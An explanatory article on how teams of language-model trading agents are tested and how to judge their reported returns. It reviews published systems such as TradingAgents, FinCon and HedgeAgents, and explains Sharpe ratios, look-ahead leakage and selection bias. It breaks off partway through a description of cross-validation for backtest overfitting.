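# Testing teams of language-model agents on simulated trading: how the tests work and what their reported returns show

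## How a team of AI agents is tested on trading

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. A language-model agent is a model inside a second program that gives it information, runs the tools it calls (a news search, a price database, a calculator) and carries out the actions it writes down. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a trading agent in which the second program gathers prices and news into a prompt, gets orders back from the model, and sends them to a broker or a simulator.

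Some researchers have a single agent do all the trading, and it may have a memory of its past trades. Others build an agent team, in which agents with separate roles exchange messages before the team makes one trading decision. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) notes that many of these teams copy investment firms, with agents that debate each other or managers that direct analysts. To test a team, its builders usually let it trade in a simulated market for a few months and report what it earned.

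### One decision, step by step

Suppose a team of agents manages $100,000 and has to decide what to do after the stock market closes at 16:00 on a Tuesday. The program that runs the agents first collects data. In Wang's test, which covers 56 large American stocks, the prompt lists each stock's return over the last 1, 5 and 21 days, how far its price is from its recent averages and yearly high, and up to three headlines from the last 72 hours. It also lists the account's cash and positions. Wang tested single agents, but a team's program would divide such material by role, so that one agent reads the news and another the price indicators.

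Each analyst then writes a short report. One model can play every role, since the agents differ in their instructions, their tools and the documents they see. The next step depends on the design. In *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an optimistic and a pessimistic researcher argue over the reports, then a trader drafts an order and a risk team revises it. In *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent consults specialists as needed, combines their evidence into a plan and passes the plan to a separate execution stage. Other teams are plain pipelines in which each agent hands its output to the next and no agent corrects errors. Discussion adds expense and delay. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) estimates that a seven-agent team costs roughly 50 cents to 2 dollars per daily decision, and that each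 round of debate takes one to three seconds.

Finally, one agent issues the order in a form that a program can read, such as an instruction to raise one stock to 10% of the portfolio. An empty list of orders means the team keeps its current holdings. Wang's simulator also makes no trades when it cannot parse the model's reply.

The simulator then fills the order by assigning the trade a price. Suppose the team orders 10,000 dollars' worth of a stock that closed on Tuesday at 200 dollars and opens on Wednesday at 202. Wang's simulator uses the Wednesday opening price and charges 5 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point) plus a tenth of the overnight jump. The jump is 1%, or 100 basis points, so the charge is 15 basis points, or 15 dollars. The simulator also charges for the order's own effect on the price, but for an order this small in a heavily traded stock, that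 charge is only cents.

Last, the simulator revalues the portfolio by multiplying each holding by its latest price and adding the cash. It does this every day, whether or not the team trades, and the updated account goes into the next prompt. A run is one complete pass through the test period, and a configuration is the choice of model, prompts, roles, memory settings and trading rules used for that run. If the team decides after every fifth close, as in Wang's test, a year-long run contains only about fifty decisions.

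### Past prices, live prices and artificial markets

Most builders use a backtest, a replay of past market data in which the system trades as if it did not know what came next. Backtests are cheap to run, and researchers can repeat the same year many times or test a later model on it and compare the results. But information from after the simulated date can influence the system's decisions. A headline may carry the wrong timestamp, or the model may have read about the period in training. Researchers call this look-ahead leakage.

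In a live test, agents make decisions before the market outcomes are known, so they cannot have seen those outcomes in advance. Zhao and colleagues ran five models this way from 13 April to 13 May 2026, on six cryptocurrencies and seventeen American stocks. Each agent started a new round of decisions every four hours and carried its account forward without resets. The test used paper trading, in which the money is simulated and orders never reach an exchange, so they cannot move the price. With real money, orders are filled in the market and the trader pays the trading costs. Wang notes that thousands of agents funded by their users already trade. The weakness of any live test is that nobody can rerun the same days to check whether a result was a fluke, or to test a newly released model under the same live conditions as the models already ranked.

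In an artificial market, the agents send their orders to a simulated exchange, which matches buyers with sellers, and the price of the latest trade becomes the market price. If many agents rush to buy, they push the price up, which never happens when a test replays recorded prices. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, calls this setting "market ecology" because the agents influence one another through prices and trades. The setting is well suited to studying crowding and instability. Its results are harder to interpret as evidence of trading ability, because an agent's profit depends on the other agents in the simulation, and how far the result carries over to a real exchange depends on how closely the simulation resembles one.

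### What the designer has to choose

Two researchers could test the same team of agents over the same year and honestly report very different returns, because the returns also depend on several choices the researchers make about the test.

The choice of assets alone can affect returns more than any trading decision. Wang's 56 stocks, bought in equal amounts and held, returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large American companies returned 17.2%. The gap comes from survivorship bias. The list consists of companies that are large today, so whoever drew it up already knew which companies would prosper. Even an agent that picked stocks from the list at random would have benefited.

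The designer also settles what the agents see. Wang ran each period with real company names and dates, and again with aliases and day numbers in their place, to make it harder for a model to recognise the episode. Then there is the rhythm of decisions. A faster rhythm yields more decisions to judge, and more trades to pay for. Nguyen and Pham reckon that a cost of 10 to 20 basis points for buying and selling again, which sounds negligible, can take 25 to 50 percentage points a year off a system that trades daily. (The sum works if the whole portfolio turns over on each of some 250 trading days, which is an extreme case.)

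The fill price also affects the reported return. In the example above, a simulator that filled the order at Tuesday's close of 200 dollars would credit the team with a gain of 100 dollars by Wednesday morning, far more than the 15 dollars of costs. If the team had read a headline published at 16:05 on Tuesday, it would have bought at a price set before the news came out.

Finally, researchers need to compare a team's return with a baseline, usually the return from buying and holding an index fund. Many studies also compare it with fixed rules, such as buying when a stock's short-run average price rises above its long-run average. Wang also swapped each stock an agent traded for a random one from the same sector on the same day. A team can beat the index and every fixed rule and still do worse than one agent working alone, so a claim about teamwork should be tested against a single-agent baseline,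 meaning one agent with the same data, tools and trading rules as the team. *When Agents Trade* (2025) includes a single-agent baseline, which trades in live stock and cryptocurrency markets alongside three other agent designs.

Nguyen and Pham decline to rank published systems by their returns because the systems they compared differ in test period, assets, market conditions, costs and baselines all at once.

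### The basic measures

Total return is the change in the portfolio's value *V* over the test, as a share of the starting value:

$$\text{total return} = \frac{V_{\text{end}} - V_{\text{start}}}{V_{\text{start}}}$$

Builders often convert a test's return to a yearly rate, which can make a short test look impressive. A gain of 5% in three months becomes 21.6% a year, assuming the next three quarters go equally well.

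Total return ignores risk. The most common correction is the Sharpe ratio, which takes its name from the economist William Sharpe. Let *r* be the portfolio's return on one day and *f* the return on a riskless asset such as short-term government debt (Treasury bills). The annualised ratio is then

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \sqrt{252}\times\frac{\text{mean}(r_t - f_t)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_t - f_t)}$$

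where 252 is the number of trading days in a year. The square root appears because, if daily returns are independent, the average gain grows in proportion to time while the typical swing grows only with its square root. A portfolio that earns 0.05% a day above the riskless rate, with daily swings of 1%, has a ratio of about 0.79.

Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.79 between 1976 and 2017. *Buffett’s Alpha* (Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen, 2018) calculates this from an average yearly return of 18.6% above Treasury bills and a yearly standard deviation of 23.5%. The ratio for the American stock market as a whole was 0.49. No other stock or mutual fund with a record of at least forty years did better than Berkshire, and the funds with much higher ratios often had a short history and a run of good returns. Short records are a weak basis for this measure.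 *The Sharpe Ratio* (Gundersen, 2022) shows that over exactly one year of daily returns, the annualised ratio equals the t-statistic of the average return, and statisticians usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they rule out chance. The ratio also penalises sudden gains as heavily as sudden losses, and negative values are uninformative, as CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* points out.

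Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from an earlier peak:

$$\text{maximum drawdown} = \max_t \frac{\text{highest value up to } t \;-\; V_t}{\text{highest value up to } t}$$

A portfolio that goes from 100 to 120, down to 90 and up to 130 has a total return of 30% and a maximum drawdown of 25%, the fall from 120 to 90. Berkshire had a larger drawdown, losing 44% of its market value between June 1998 and February 2000 while the stock market gained 32%.

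None of these measures separates what a trader picked from what the market handed out. For that, researchers fit a regression to the daily returns, with *m* as the return of the whole market:

$$r_t - f_t = \alpha + \beta\,(m_t - f_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

Beta (β) is the portfolio's market exposure. A portfolio with a beta of 0.5 tends to rise or fall half as much as the market. Alpha (α) is the average daily return that market exposure doesn't explain, and ε is the day's unexplained remainder. Berkshire had a beta of 0.69 and the market earned 7.5% a year above Treasury bills, so market exposure accounts for about 5.2 of Berkshire's 18.6 percentage points and leaves more than 13 as alpha.

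Even this alpha may not reflect skill at picking stocks. Some investing styles, such as buying recent winners, earn returns of their own, and researchers add a term to the regression for each style whose effect they want to remove. Wang used four terms: the market, small companies against large ones, growth stocks against the market, and recent winners against recent losers. When Frazzini and colleagues added terms for safe, high-quality stocks, Berkshire's alpha shrank until they could no longer distinguish it from zero. The size of the alpha therefore depends on which styles the regression includes, and a shorter list leaves more alpha.

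### Half in cash

The S&P 500 fund in Wang's test lost 18.6% in 2022. A $100,000 portfolio with half its money in that fund and half in cash earning no interest would have fallen to $90,700, because the invested $50,000 would have shrunk to $40,700. This 9.3% loss would count as beating the market by 9.3 percentage points, even though nobody made any decisions after the first day.

The policy's maximum drawdown also looks good, at about 12% against 24.5% for the fund. The Sharpe ratio is less misleading, since holding half the stock roughly halves both the average return and the swings, but in a falling year the policy and the fund both have negative ratios, which are hard to interpret. The regression correctly gives a beta near 0.5 and an alpha near zero. In 2026, when the fund gained 12.1% between January and mid-November, the same policy would have trailed the market by about six points.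 On average, Wang's six models all lost less than the market in 2022, which Wang attributes to their holding less stock.

### From a return to a claim about teamwork

Builders who report that their agent team made money usually want to show, among other things, that the team trades well. A high return supports that conclusion only if it did not come from look-ahead leakage, market exposure, costs that the simulator left out, a lucky run, or trying many configurations and reporting the best.

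Even real trading skill would not establish the other conclusion, that the team trades well because its agents work well together. The skill might come from the underlying model, an unusually good supply of news, or one line of instructions. When Wang added a rule to a single agent's prompt that asked for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, the agent's share in stocks dropped by 30.3 points and its maximum drawdown by 9.4 points. A team with a cautious risk manager could produce the same pattern, and its builders could easily attribute it to the agents' discussion. Zhao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their live test of tool use, where the model with the highest return had the lowest score for how well it used its tools.

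To attribute a result to collaboration, a researcher has to change only the collaboration. One way is an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of the system, such as the debate. Another is to compare the team with a single-agent baseline, ideally one given as much computing as the whole team, because a team that calls a model eleven times per decision might owe its advantage to the extra calls. In March 2026, Nguyen and Pham hypothesized that the way agents coordinate matters more than the choice of model, and wrote that nobody had yet run the controlled experiment that could settle it. Zhao and colleagues' test that spring came closer than most because it ran the same models as single agents and in manager-led teams, over the same days in the same markets.

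## What the builders of trading teams have reported

Five of the best-known trading teams date from 2024 and 2025, and their builders reported headline returns from 23% over three months to 405% over three years. *Vibe-Trading* lists teams that rehearse strategies in simulated trading, in addition to the debating and manager-led teams already described. The best systems may be unpublished, because people in trading tend to keep strong findings private, as the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

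### A team that debates

Xiao and colleagues modelled TradingAgents on a small investment firm. Four analyst agents work at the same time. The fundamentals analyst reads financial statements, earnings reports and records of company insiders' share trades. The sentiment analyst reads Reddit and X, the news analyst follows the press and government announcements, and the technical analyst calculates indicators from past prices and trading volumes. Each adds a short report to a shared record.

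Two researchers, one bullish and one bearish, then read those reports and argue for as many rounds as a facilitator agent allows. The facilitator decides which side prevailed and records it. The trader decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and writes down the reasons. Three risk agents (one bold, one neutral, one cautious) argue over the trader's decision, and a fund manager makes the last adjustments and executes the trade. Outside the two debates, the agents communicate only through written reports. Xiao and colleagues chose written reports because early details get lost or distorted in long conversations between agents, as in the game of telephone.

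OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did the analysis and made the decisions. The faster GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini fetched data and wrote summaries. Each decision took eleven model calls and more than twenty tool calls, and this expense limited the backtest to the period from 1 January to 29 March 2024. The team traded one stock at a time:

| Stock | Buying and holding | TradingAgents | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
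|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −5.23% | 26.62% | 8.21 | 0.91% |
| Google | 7.78% | 24.36% | 6.39 | 1.69% |
| Amazon | 17.1% | 23.21% | 5.60 | 2.11% |

The team could make money while Apple's stock fell by selling short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later, ideally at a lower price.

These ratios are extraordinary compared with Berkshire Hathaway's long-run Sharpe ratio of 0.79. Xiao and colleagues were surprised by them. They write in a footnote that a ratio above 3 counts as excellent, that they reviewed the team's decisions to check the calculation, and that the team happened to have few pullbacks in those months. The lack of pullbacks describes the result more than it explains it, since a high Sharpe ratio reflects steady gains with few pullbacks.

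Other details in the paper are odd. The description of the test names Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google, but the results table covers only Apple, Google and Amazon, which could easily be a flattering selection. The table also gives an annualised return of 30.5% for Apple, although a gain of 26.62% per quarter compounds to about 157% a year. It lists a Sharpe ratio of 2.12 for one of the fixed trading rules on Google, even though that rule lost money there. These problems don't change the headline returns, but they are a reason to want an independent re-run before relying on them.

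Xiao and colleagues conclude that "fostering agentic debate significantly enhances trading performance", but their comparison can't support that because none of their five baselines was a language-model agent. The baselines were buying and holding and four fixed rules. A single agent running on o1-preview with the same news might have done as well as the team. They also credit the debates among the risk agents with keeping drawdowns low, but on each of the three stocks at least one fixed rule had a smaller drawdown.

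### A manager over analysts

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2024) left debate out of *FinCon* because they considered long discussions among agents slow and expensive. Each analyst agent handles one kind of source, such as news, company filings, audio recordings of earnings calls or price tables. The analysts report to a manager agent, which alone decides what to trade.

When FinCon runs a portfolio, the manager chooses only the direction for each stock. A conventional optimiser then chooses the sizes by solving

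$$\max_{w}\; w^{\top}\mu - w^{\top}\Sigma w$$

where *w* is the list of portfolio weights, *μ* the expected returns and *Σ* a matrix of how the stocks vary together, both estimated from past returns. A "buy" restricts a stock's weight to between 0 and 1, a "sell" to between −1 and 0 (a short position), and a "hold" sets it to 0. So some of FinCon's trading is ordinary portfolio mathematics from the 1950s, with the agents supplying the signs.

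FinCon also has two forms of risk control. The first tracks the average of the worst 1% of daily results, and when that figure drops, the manager trades cautiously for the day. The second works only in training. FinCon traded through January to early October 2022 four times. After each pass from the second onward, a model compared the more profitable pass with the less profitable one and rewrote the investment guidelines in the agents' prompts. For Google stock, about 82% of trading actions matched between the third and fourth passes, up from 47% between the first and second. The final guidelines stayed fixed for the test, which ran from 5 October 2022 to 10 June 2023. Every agent used GPT-4 Turbo, and Yu and colleagues reported the median of five runs, which gives some protection against a lucky result.

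The 114% return that people quote for FinCon came from one portfolio of three stocks, Tesla, Microsoft and Pfizer. Holding the three in equal amounts returned 9.3%. A second portfolio of Amazon, General Motors and Eli Lilly returned 32.9%, compared with 15.1% for equal holdings. According to the caption on these results, FinCon leads on every measure, but its maximum drawdown on the second portfolio was 21.5%, worse than the 14.7% for equal holdings. In separate tests on eight single stocks, its returns ranged from 17.5% on the Chinese carmaker Nio, whose shares lost 77.2% over the period, to 82.9% on Tesla.

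The stocks in these portfolios were chosen partly with information from the future. FinCon's stock selection agent picked them from a pool of 42, and Yu and colleagues admitted a stock to the pool only if it had more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods combined. An investor starting on 5 October 2022 could not have drawn up the same list, because nobody could have known then how many articles would appear about a company by the following June. Heavy coverage often goes with large price moves in either direction, and a team that reads the news and can sell short has the most to gain from large moves. The filter doesn't explain why FinCon beat equal holdings, because the comparison portfolios contained the same stocks, but it does limit the results to companies that turned out to be newsworthy.

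Yu and colleagues presented FinCon at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. They attribute its lead to its risk control and to how its analysts condense information for the manager. Their evidence is better than that for TradingAgents because they also ran other language-model traders on GPT-4 Turbo, including two they describe as single-agent designs. The best of these rivals made 34.6% trading Tesla stock. But the rivals also had different tools, memories and ways of learning, so we can't attribute the gap to teamwork alone.

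### Managers who call meetings

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report the largest return, in *HedgeAgents*. They wanted a team that would avoid heavy losses when markets fall quickly, since earlier systems had lost as much as 20% in such periods. The team has three analyst agents. Dave trades Bitcoin, Bob trades stocks from the Dow Jones index and Emily trades currencies. A manager agent called Otto divides the money among them.

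The four agents coordinate in three kinds of meeting. Every 30 days, each analyst reports profits and requests a budget from Otto, and an optimiser sets the split by weighing expected returns against risks. At the end of each investment cycle, the analysts discuss typical cases from their own memories and store the lessons in a shared memory. Otto calls an emergency meeting when an asset's price moves by more than 5% in a day or 10% in three days.

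HedgeAgents, running on a November 2023 version of GPT-4, returned 405.3% from 2021 to 2023, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.41. Over the same years, Bitcoin gained 44.0% and the Dow Jones index gained 24.7%. In separate tests on single assets, the team made about 210% on Bitcoin, 160% on Apple and 9% on the Chinese yuan. To reach 405%, it would have had to move money between assets at very good times or do far better on other Dow stocks than on Apple.

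The paper gives two different figures for the full system's maximum drawdown, 14.21% in the main comparison and 8.68% in the table on the meetings. It also describes in detail an emergency in which Bitcoin had dropped by 10.22% with 56.8% of the portfolio invested in it. Otto responded with a plan that included trading options, and total assets rose by 8.6% in two days. But the dataset that Li and colleagues describe consists of Bitcoin, currencies and stocks, with no option prices that a simulator could have used to value such trades.

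Li and colleagues also tried other models in the same roles. ChatGLM-6B, a small open model, still returned 231.7% and had the highest Sharpe ratio of the six models tested, at 2.88. They take the similar results across models as a sign that the framework is robust. But if a model that weak can more than triple the money, some of the profit may come from the test itself, and little from the agents' judgment.

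Later that year the same five researchers kept the agents' names and gave three of them new jobs. In the second system, *QuantAgents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Emily analyses news, Dave watches risk, and Bob tests strategies on past data. At a weekly meeting Bob presents the strategies that would have done best so far, the other two suggest changes, and Otto decides how far to follow them. In a test on Nasdaq-100 stocks with GPT-4o, the system returned 299.6% from 2021 to 2023, against 32.5% for the index, and had a Sharpe ratio of 3.11.

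OpenAI released that version of GPT-4o in May 2024, after the test period ended, so the model may have learned in training what happened in those years. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such leakage may affect their backtest, but argue that "impeccable live trading performance" proves the system works. They report live returns of 111.9% on mainland Chinese stocks and 97.7% on Hong Kong stocks from the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, with trading costs included.

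Live results like these would be much stronger evidence than any backtest if readers could check them. The results table lists only QuantAgents' own figures, without a market index for the same months, and the paper doesn't say how much money the team managed. Its appendix also gives two different periods for the live test, with the overview placing it in the first three quarters of 2024. HedgeAgents had a similar test over those three quarters, after the release of its model, and made 68.4%.

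### Competition in place of discussion

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ContestTrade*, suspected that agents who pool their opinions may amplify each other's noise. Their agents compete for influence instead. Data agents summarise the day's news, filings and prices. Once the next day's prices are known, the system scores each summary by rating every stock it mentions from −2 to 2 and multiplying each rating by the stock's price change. A statistical model uses past scores to predict which data agents will be useful over the next few days, and the system forwards a selection of the most promising summaries.

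A second group, the research agents, reads this selection. Each research agent has its own investing philosophy, such as following trends or betting on reversals, and proposes its own trades. The system then predicts a Sharpe ratio *û* for each agent from its recent results and from the marks that a panel of model judges gives its reasoning. Agent *i* receives this share of the capital:

$$w_i = \frac{\max(0,\hat{u}_i)}{\sum_j \max(0,\hat{u}_j)}$$

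An agent with a predicted ratio of 2 therefore gets twice as much money as one with a ratio of 1, and an agent with a negative prediction gets nothing.

ContestTrade ran on DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, two Chinese open models. From January to June 2025 it returned 52.8% on mainland Chinese stocks, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.12, while the market index gained 4.4%. MASS, an earlier multi-agent system without such a contest, lost 19.1% under the same trading rules. But the contest's predictions were only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.05 for the data agents and 0.08 for the research agents on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect ranking.

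Of the five teams' builders, Zhao and colleagues are the most careful about what they claim. They charge 0.1% per transaction, apply the Chinese market's limits on daily price moves, and acknowledge that they ran one backtest without confidence intervals. The timing of their trades is still unclear. The agents form their portfolio after the market closes, and the simulator calculates returns from one close to the next. If it starts from the close that has just passed, the agents are buying at a price set before the evening news they have already read.

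### Why nobody can rank these returns

| Team | Test period | Assets | Reported return | Buying and holding, or index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TradingAgents | Jan–Mar 2024 | Apple, Google or Amazon | 23.2% to 26.6% | −5.2% to 17.1% |
| FinCon | Oct 2022–Jun 2023 | Tesla, Microsoft, Pfizer | 113.8% | 9.3% |
| HedgeAgents | 2021–2023 | Bitcoin, currencies, Dow Jones stocks | 405.3% | 12.7% to 44.0% |
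| QuantAgents | 2021–2023 | Nasdaq-100 stocks | 299.6% | 32.5% |
| ContestTrade | Jan–Jun 2025 | Mainland Chinese stocks | 52.8% | 4.4% |

HedgeAgents reported the largest total return by a wide margin, but its test was twelve times as long as that of TradingAgents. Converting the returns to yearly rates reverses the order. HedgeAgents falls to 72% a year and QuantAgents to 59%, while ContestTrade rises to about 133%, TradingAgents to between 130% and 157%, and FinCon's better portfolio to about 200%. This second ranking is no more reliable than the first, because yearly rates make short tests look better. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a benchmarking study that found some builders had tested over short periods of rising markets.

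The assets matter as much as the period. For their QuantAgents paper, Li and colleagues re-ran HedgeAgents with the same design, on Nasdaq-100 stocks and with GPT-4o. Its return over the same three years fell by more than two fifths, from 405.3% on its original assets to 230.4%.

The papers also differ in how they report trading costs. ContestTrade's return is net of its 0.1% charge, whereas the HedgeAgents and QuantAgents papers give no trading cost for their three-year backtests. Costs can greatly reduce a return over three years. If HedgeAgents had paid 0.1% of its portfolio on each of about 750 trading days, its 405% return would have shrunk to about 140%, though the team may have traded much less than this assumes.

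These are early results from old models. Four of the five teams used GPT-4 models or o1-preview, which are several generations older than OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second among all models in November 2026. A newer model might well trade better, but replaying 2021 to 2023 would be a poor test of that, because a newer model is more likely to have been trained on text about how those years ended.

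## What statistics says about short records and the best of many attempts

A team with no trading skill can get a high Sharpe ratio even without access to information from the future. The test may be so short that a few good weeks dominate the result, or the builders may have tried many versions and reported the best one. In each case, statisticians can estimate how high a ratio to expect from chance alone.

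### How far off a Sharpe ratio can be

Suppose a team's daily returns are independent of one another and have a true standard deviation σ. The average return over *T* days typically misses the true average by σ/√*T*, because good and bad days partly cancel. The daily Sharpe ratio is that average (above the riskless rate) divided by the standard deviation, so it typically misses its true value by about 1/√*T*. Annualising multiplies the ratio by √252, and the error with it:

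$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{252}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} = \sqrt{\frac{252}{T}}$$

The standard error is about 2.0 for 60 trading days (roughly three months), 1.0 for a year and 0.5 for four years. Measuring returns every hour wouldn't shrink it, because the larger factor needed to convert hourly ratios to yearly ones cancels the gain from having more observations.

Berkshire Hathaway, for example, has a ratio of 0.79. If that is its true ratio, the ratio measured over 60 days would fall between −3.2 and 4.8 in 95% of cases. A ratio of 0.79 is two standard errors above zero only after more than six years of daily returns.

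This shortcut is accurate for modest ratios. For large ones, the error in the measured standard deviation starts to matter too, and Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived a fuller formula. With SR for the annualised ratio, it reads:

$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1+\text{SR}^2/(2\times 252)}{\text{years}}}$$

The extra term barely changes the standard error at a ratio of 0.79, but it raises the three-month standard error from 2.0 to 2.2 at 8.21, the ratio TradingAgents reported for Apple.

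Lopsided returns can matter more. Some strategies make a little money on most days and occasionally lose a lot, a pattern that statisticians call negative skew. Kurtosis measures how heavily extreme days weigh in the record, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. If *x* is the daily ratio, *s* the skewness and *k* the kurtosis, the standard error of *x* is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - s\,x + \frac{k-1}{4}\,x^2}{T-1}}$$

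A skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10 would add only 7% to the error on a ratio like Berkshire's, but they would raise the error on the ratio of 8.21 to about 3.6. A three-month record may contain none of the rare bad days, and then the measured skewness doesn't reflect the risk of them.

Finally, returns on successive days may be related. If a tenth of each day's deviation from the average return carries over into the next day, gains and losses cancel less and the true standard error is about 11% larger than the shortcut gives. Lo showed that such dependence also makes it generally wrong to convert a monthly ratio to a yearly one by multiplying by √12. Calm and turbulent days tend to come in runs, and *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the standard error that accounts for this.

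TradingAgents reports a Sharpe ratio of 8.21 over three months. If returns are well behaved, that is about four standard errors above zero, and the true ratio plausibly lies between 4.0 and 12.4. That range is very wide, but even its lower end would be exceptional, so the shortness of the record doesn't explain why the ratio is so high.

### The best of twelve

The calculation so far assumes that the builders ran one configuration and reported the result. Builders often try several configurations and then pick one. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations. If none of the 12 has any skill, each measured ratio is a random draw around zero, and the highest will usually be well above zero.

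Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the average height of the best of *N* independent draws, in standard errors:

$$E[\max{}_N] \approx 0.423\;h\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right) + 0.577\;h\!\left(\frac{1}{eN}\right)$$

Here *h*(*p*) is the value that a random draw from the bell curve exceeds with probability *p*, and *e* is about 2.718. The weight 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, and 0.423 is one minus that. One draw in 12 exceeds 1.38, and about one in 33 exceeds 1.87. The weighted average of these two values is 1.66, slightly above the exact answer of 1.63. Over 60 days, one standard error of the annualised Sharpe ratio is about 2.05, so the best of 12 worthless configurations will show a ratio of about 3.4 on average.

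| Independent configurations without skill | Best one, in standard errors | Sharpe ratio over 60 days | Over one year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

Ordinary significance tests also fail when a study tries many configurations. A test that has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a configuration with no skill has a 46% chance of passing at least one of 12 such configurations, if they are independent.

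Bailey and colleagues turn the formula around to ask how long a backtest must be. To keep the best of *N* skill-less configurations from averaging a ratio above some level, the test needs at least

$$\text{years} \approx \left(\frac{E[\max_N]}{\text{chosen level}}\right)^2$$

With five years of data, a researcher can try 45 configurations before the best is expected to reach an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck alone. Trying twelve configurations requires about two and three-quarter years of data. Three months is too short for even two, because the better of two strategies with no skill already averages a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over that period.

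ContestTrade's ratio of 3.12 over half a year is about 2.2 standard errors above zero. The best of roughly 40 independent versions with no skill would average the same, so how impressive the result is depends on how many versions its builders tried. HedgeAgents and QuantAgents had ratios of 2.41 and 3.11 over three years, while even the best of a thousand such versions would average only 1.9. TradingAgents' 8.21 likewise exceeds the 6.7 in the table. Luck and selection are poor explanations for these last three results, unless the returns were far from bell-shaped. The other possible explanations are trading skill, a favourable market, errors in the simulator and look-ahead leakage.

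### How FinMem's builders picked a setting

FinMem is a single agent with a layered memory, in which daily news fades quickly and annual reports are kept longer. In *FINMEM*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on five stocks from 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023. The agent has three risk settings: risk-seeking, risk-averse and self-adaptive, which switches between the other two depending on whether the agent has recently made or lost money. Yu and colleagues ran all three through the test period and reported the one with the highest return. An investor would have had to choose a setting before the period began, without knowing which would do best.

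For Microsoft, the risk-seeking setting had the highest return, 23.3%, against 19.1% for the self-adaptive setting. Their Sharpe ratios were 1.44 and 1.04, but the standard error over half a year is about 1.4, so neither ratio is clearly different from zero. The difference between the two ratios has a smaller error because both settings traded the same stock. The self-adaptive setting did best on the other four stocks, so if Yu and colleagues had committed to it in advance, only the Microsoft figure would have changed. Committing to a different setting could have lowered the reported returns more. In a separate test on Tesla from June to December 2022, the self-adaptive setting was the only one of the three that made money.

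Yu and colleagues write that GPT-4 Turbo's results over the same months of Tesla trading were a main factor in choosing it for the main comparison. The two test periods overlap by almost three months.

They state all this openly, which most builders don't. They also averaged five runs and used a significance test to compare FinMem with the runner-up. As Xu and colleagues point out, neither step adjusts for choosing the setting by its test result. Repeated runs measure only the model's randomness, because every run uses the same six months of prices.

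### Deflating the winner

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for both selection and lopsided returns. It raises the bar from zero to the ratio that the best of *N* skill-less trials would reach, and then asks how convincingly the winner clears it. With *x* as the winner's daily ratio and *V* as the variance of the daily ratios across all the trials, the bar is

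$$x_0 = \sqrt{V}\times E[\max{}_N]$$

and the deflated Sharpe ratio is

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(x - x_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - s\,x + \frac{k-1}{4}\,x^2}}\right)$$

Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw from the bell curve falls below *z*, so the result is a probability, despite its name. Researchers usually require at least 0.95.

*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a tutorial with code, includes an example of a strategy that earned an annualised Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days, about five years. It was the best of 100 trials whose annualised ratios had a variance of 0.5, and its returns had a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The bar is √0.5 × 2.53, or about 1.79. The strategy clears that by 0.71, but its deflated ratio is 0.90, too low to pass. If it had been the best of about 45 trials with the same variance, it would just have passed. If it had been the only trial, the bar would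 have been zero and its deflated ratio above 0.999.

A value of 0.90 means that a strategy whose true ratio was only as high as the bar would do this well 10% of the time. Reading it as a 90% chance that the strategy works is one of five common errors that López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*. Another is failing to adjust for multiple tests.

### Does the winner keep winning?

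Another approach is to check whether choosing the best configuration helps at all. Many builders hold back part of the data for a final test. That works only if nobody changes the system after seeing the result. Even then, a researcher who lived through the held-back years already knows roughly what happened in them. The test also has to be long enough. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) cites a rule of thumb that rejects hold-out tests on fewer than 1,000 observations, or about four years of daily returns.

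They define the probability of backtest overfitting as the chance that the configuration with the best past performance falls below the median of all configurations on other data. To estimate it, they cut the record into pieces and reuse every piece, a procedure with the unwieldy name of combinatorially symmetric cross-validation:

1. Put the returns in a table with one row per day and one column per configuration.
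2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, typically 16, and keep the days in each block in order.
3. Choose 8 of the 16 blocks as the selection half. The other 8 form the test half.
4. Find the configuration with the best Sharpe ratio in the selection half.
5. Find its rank in the test half, counting from the worst, and divide by the number of configurations plus one. Call this ω.
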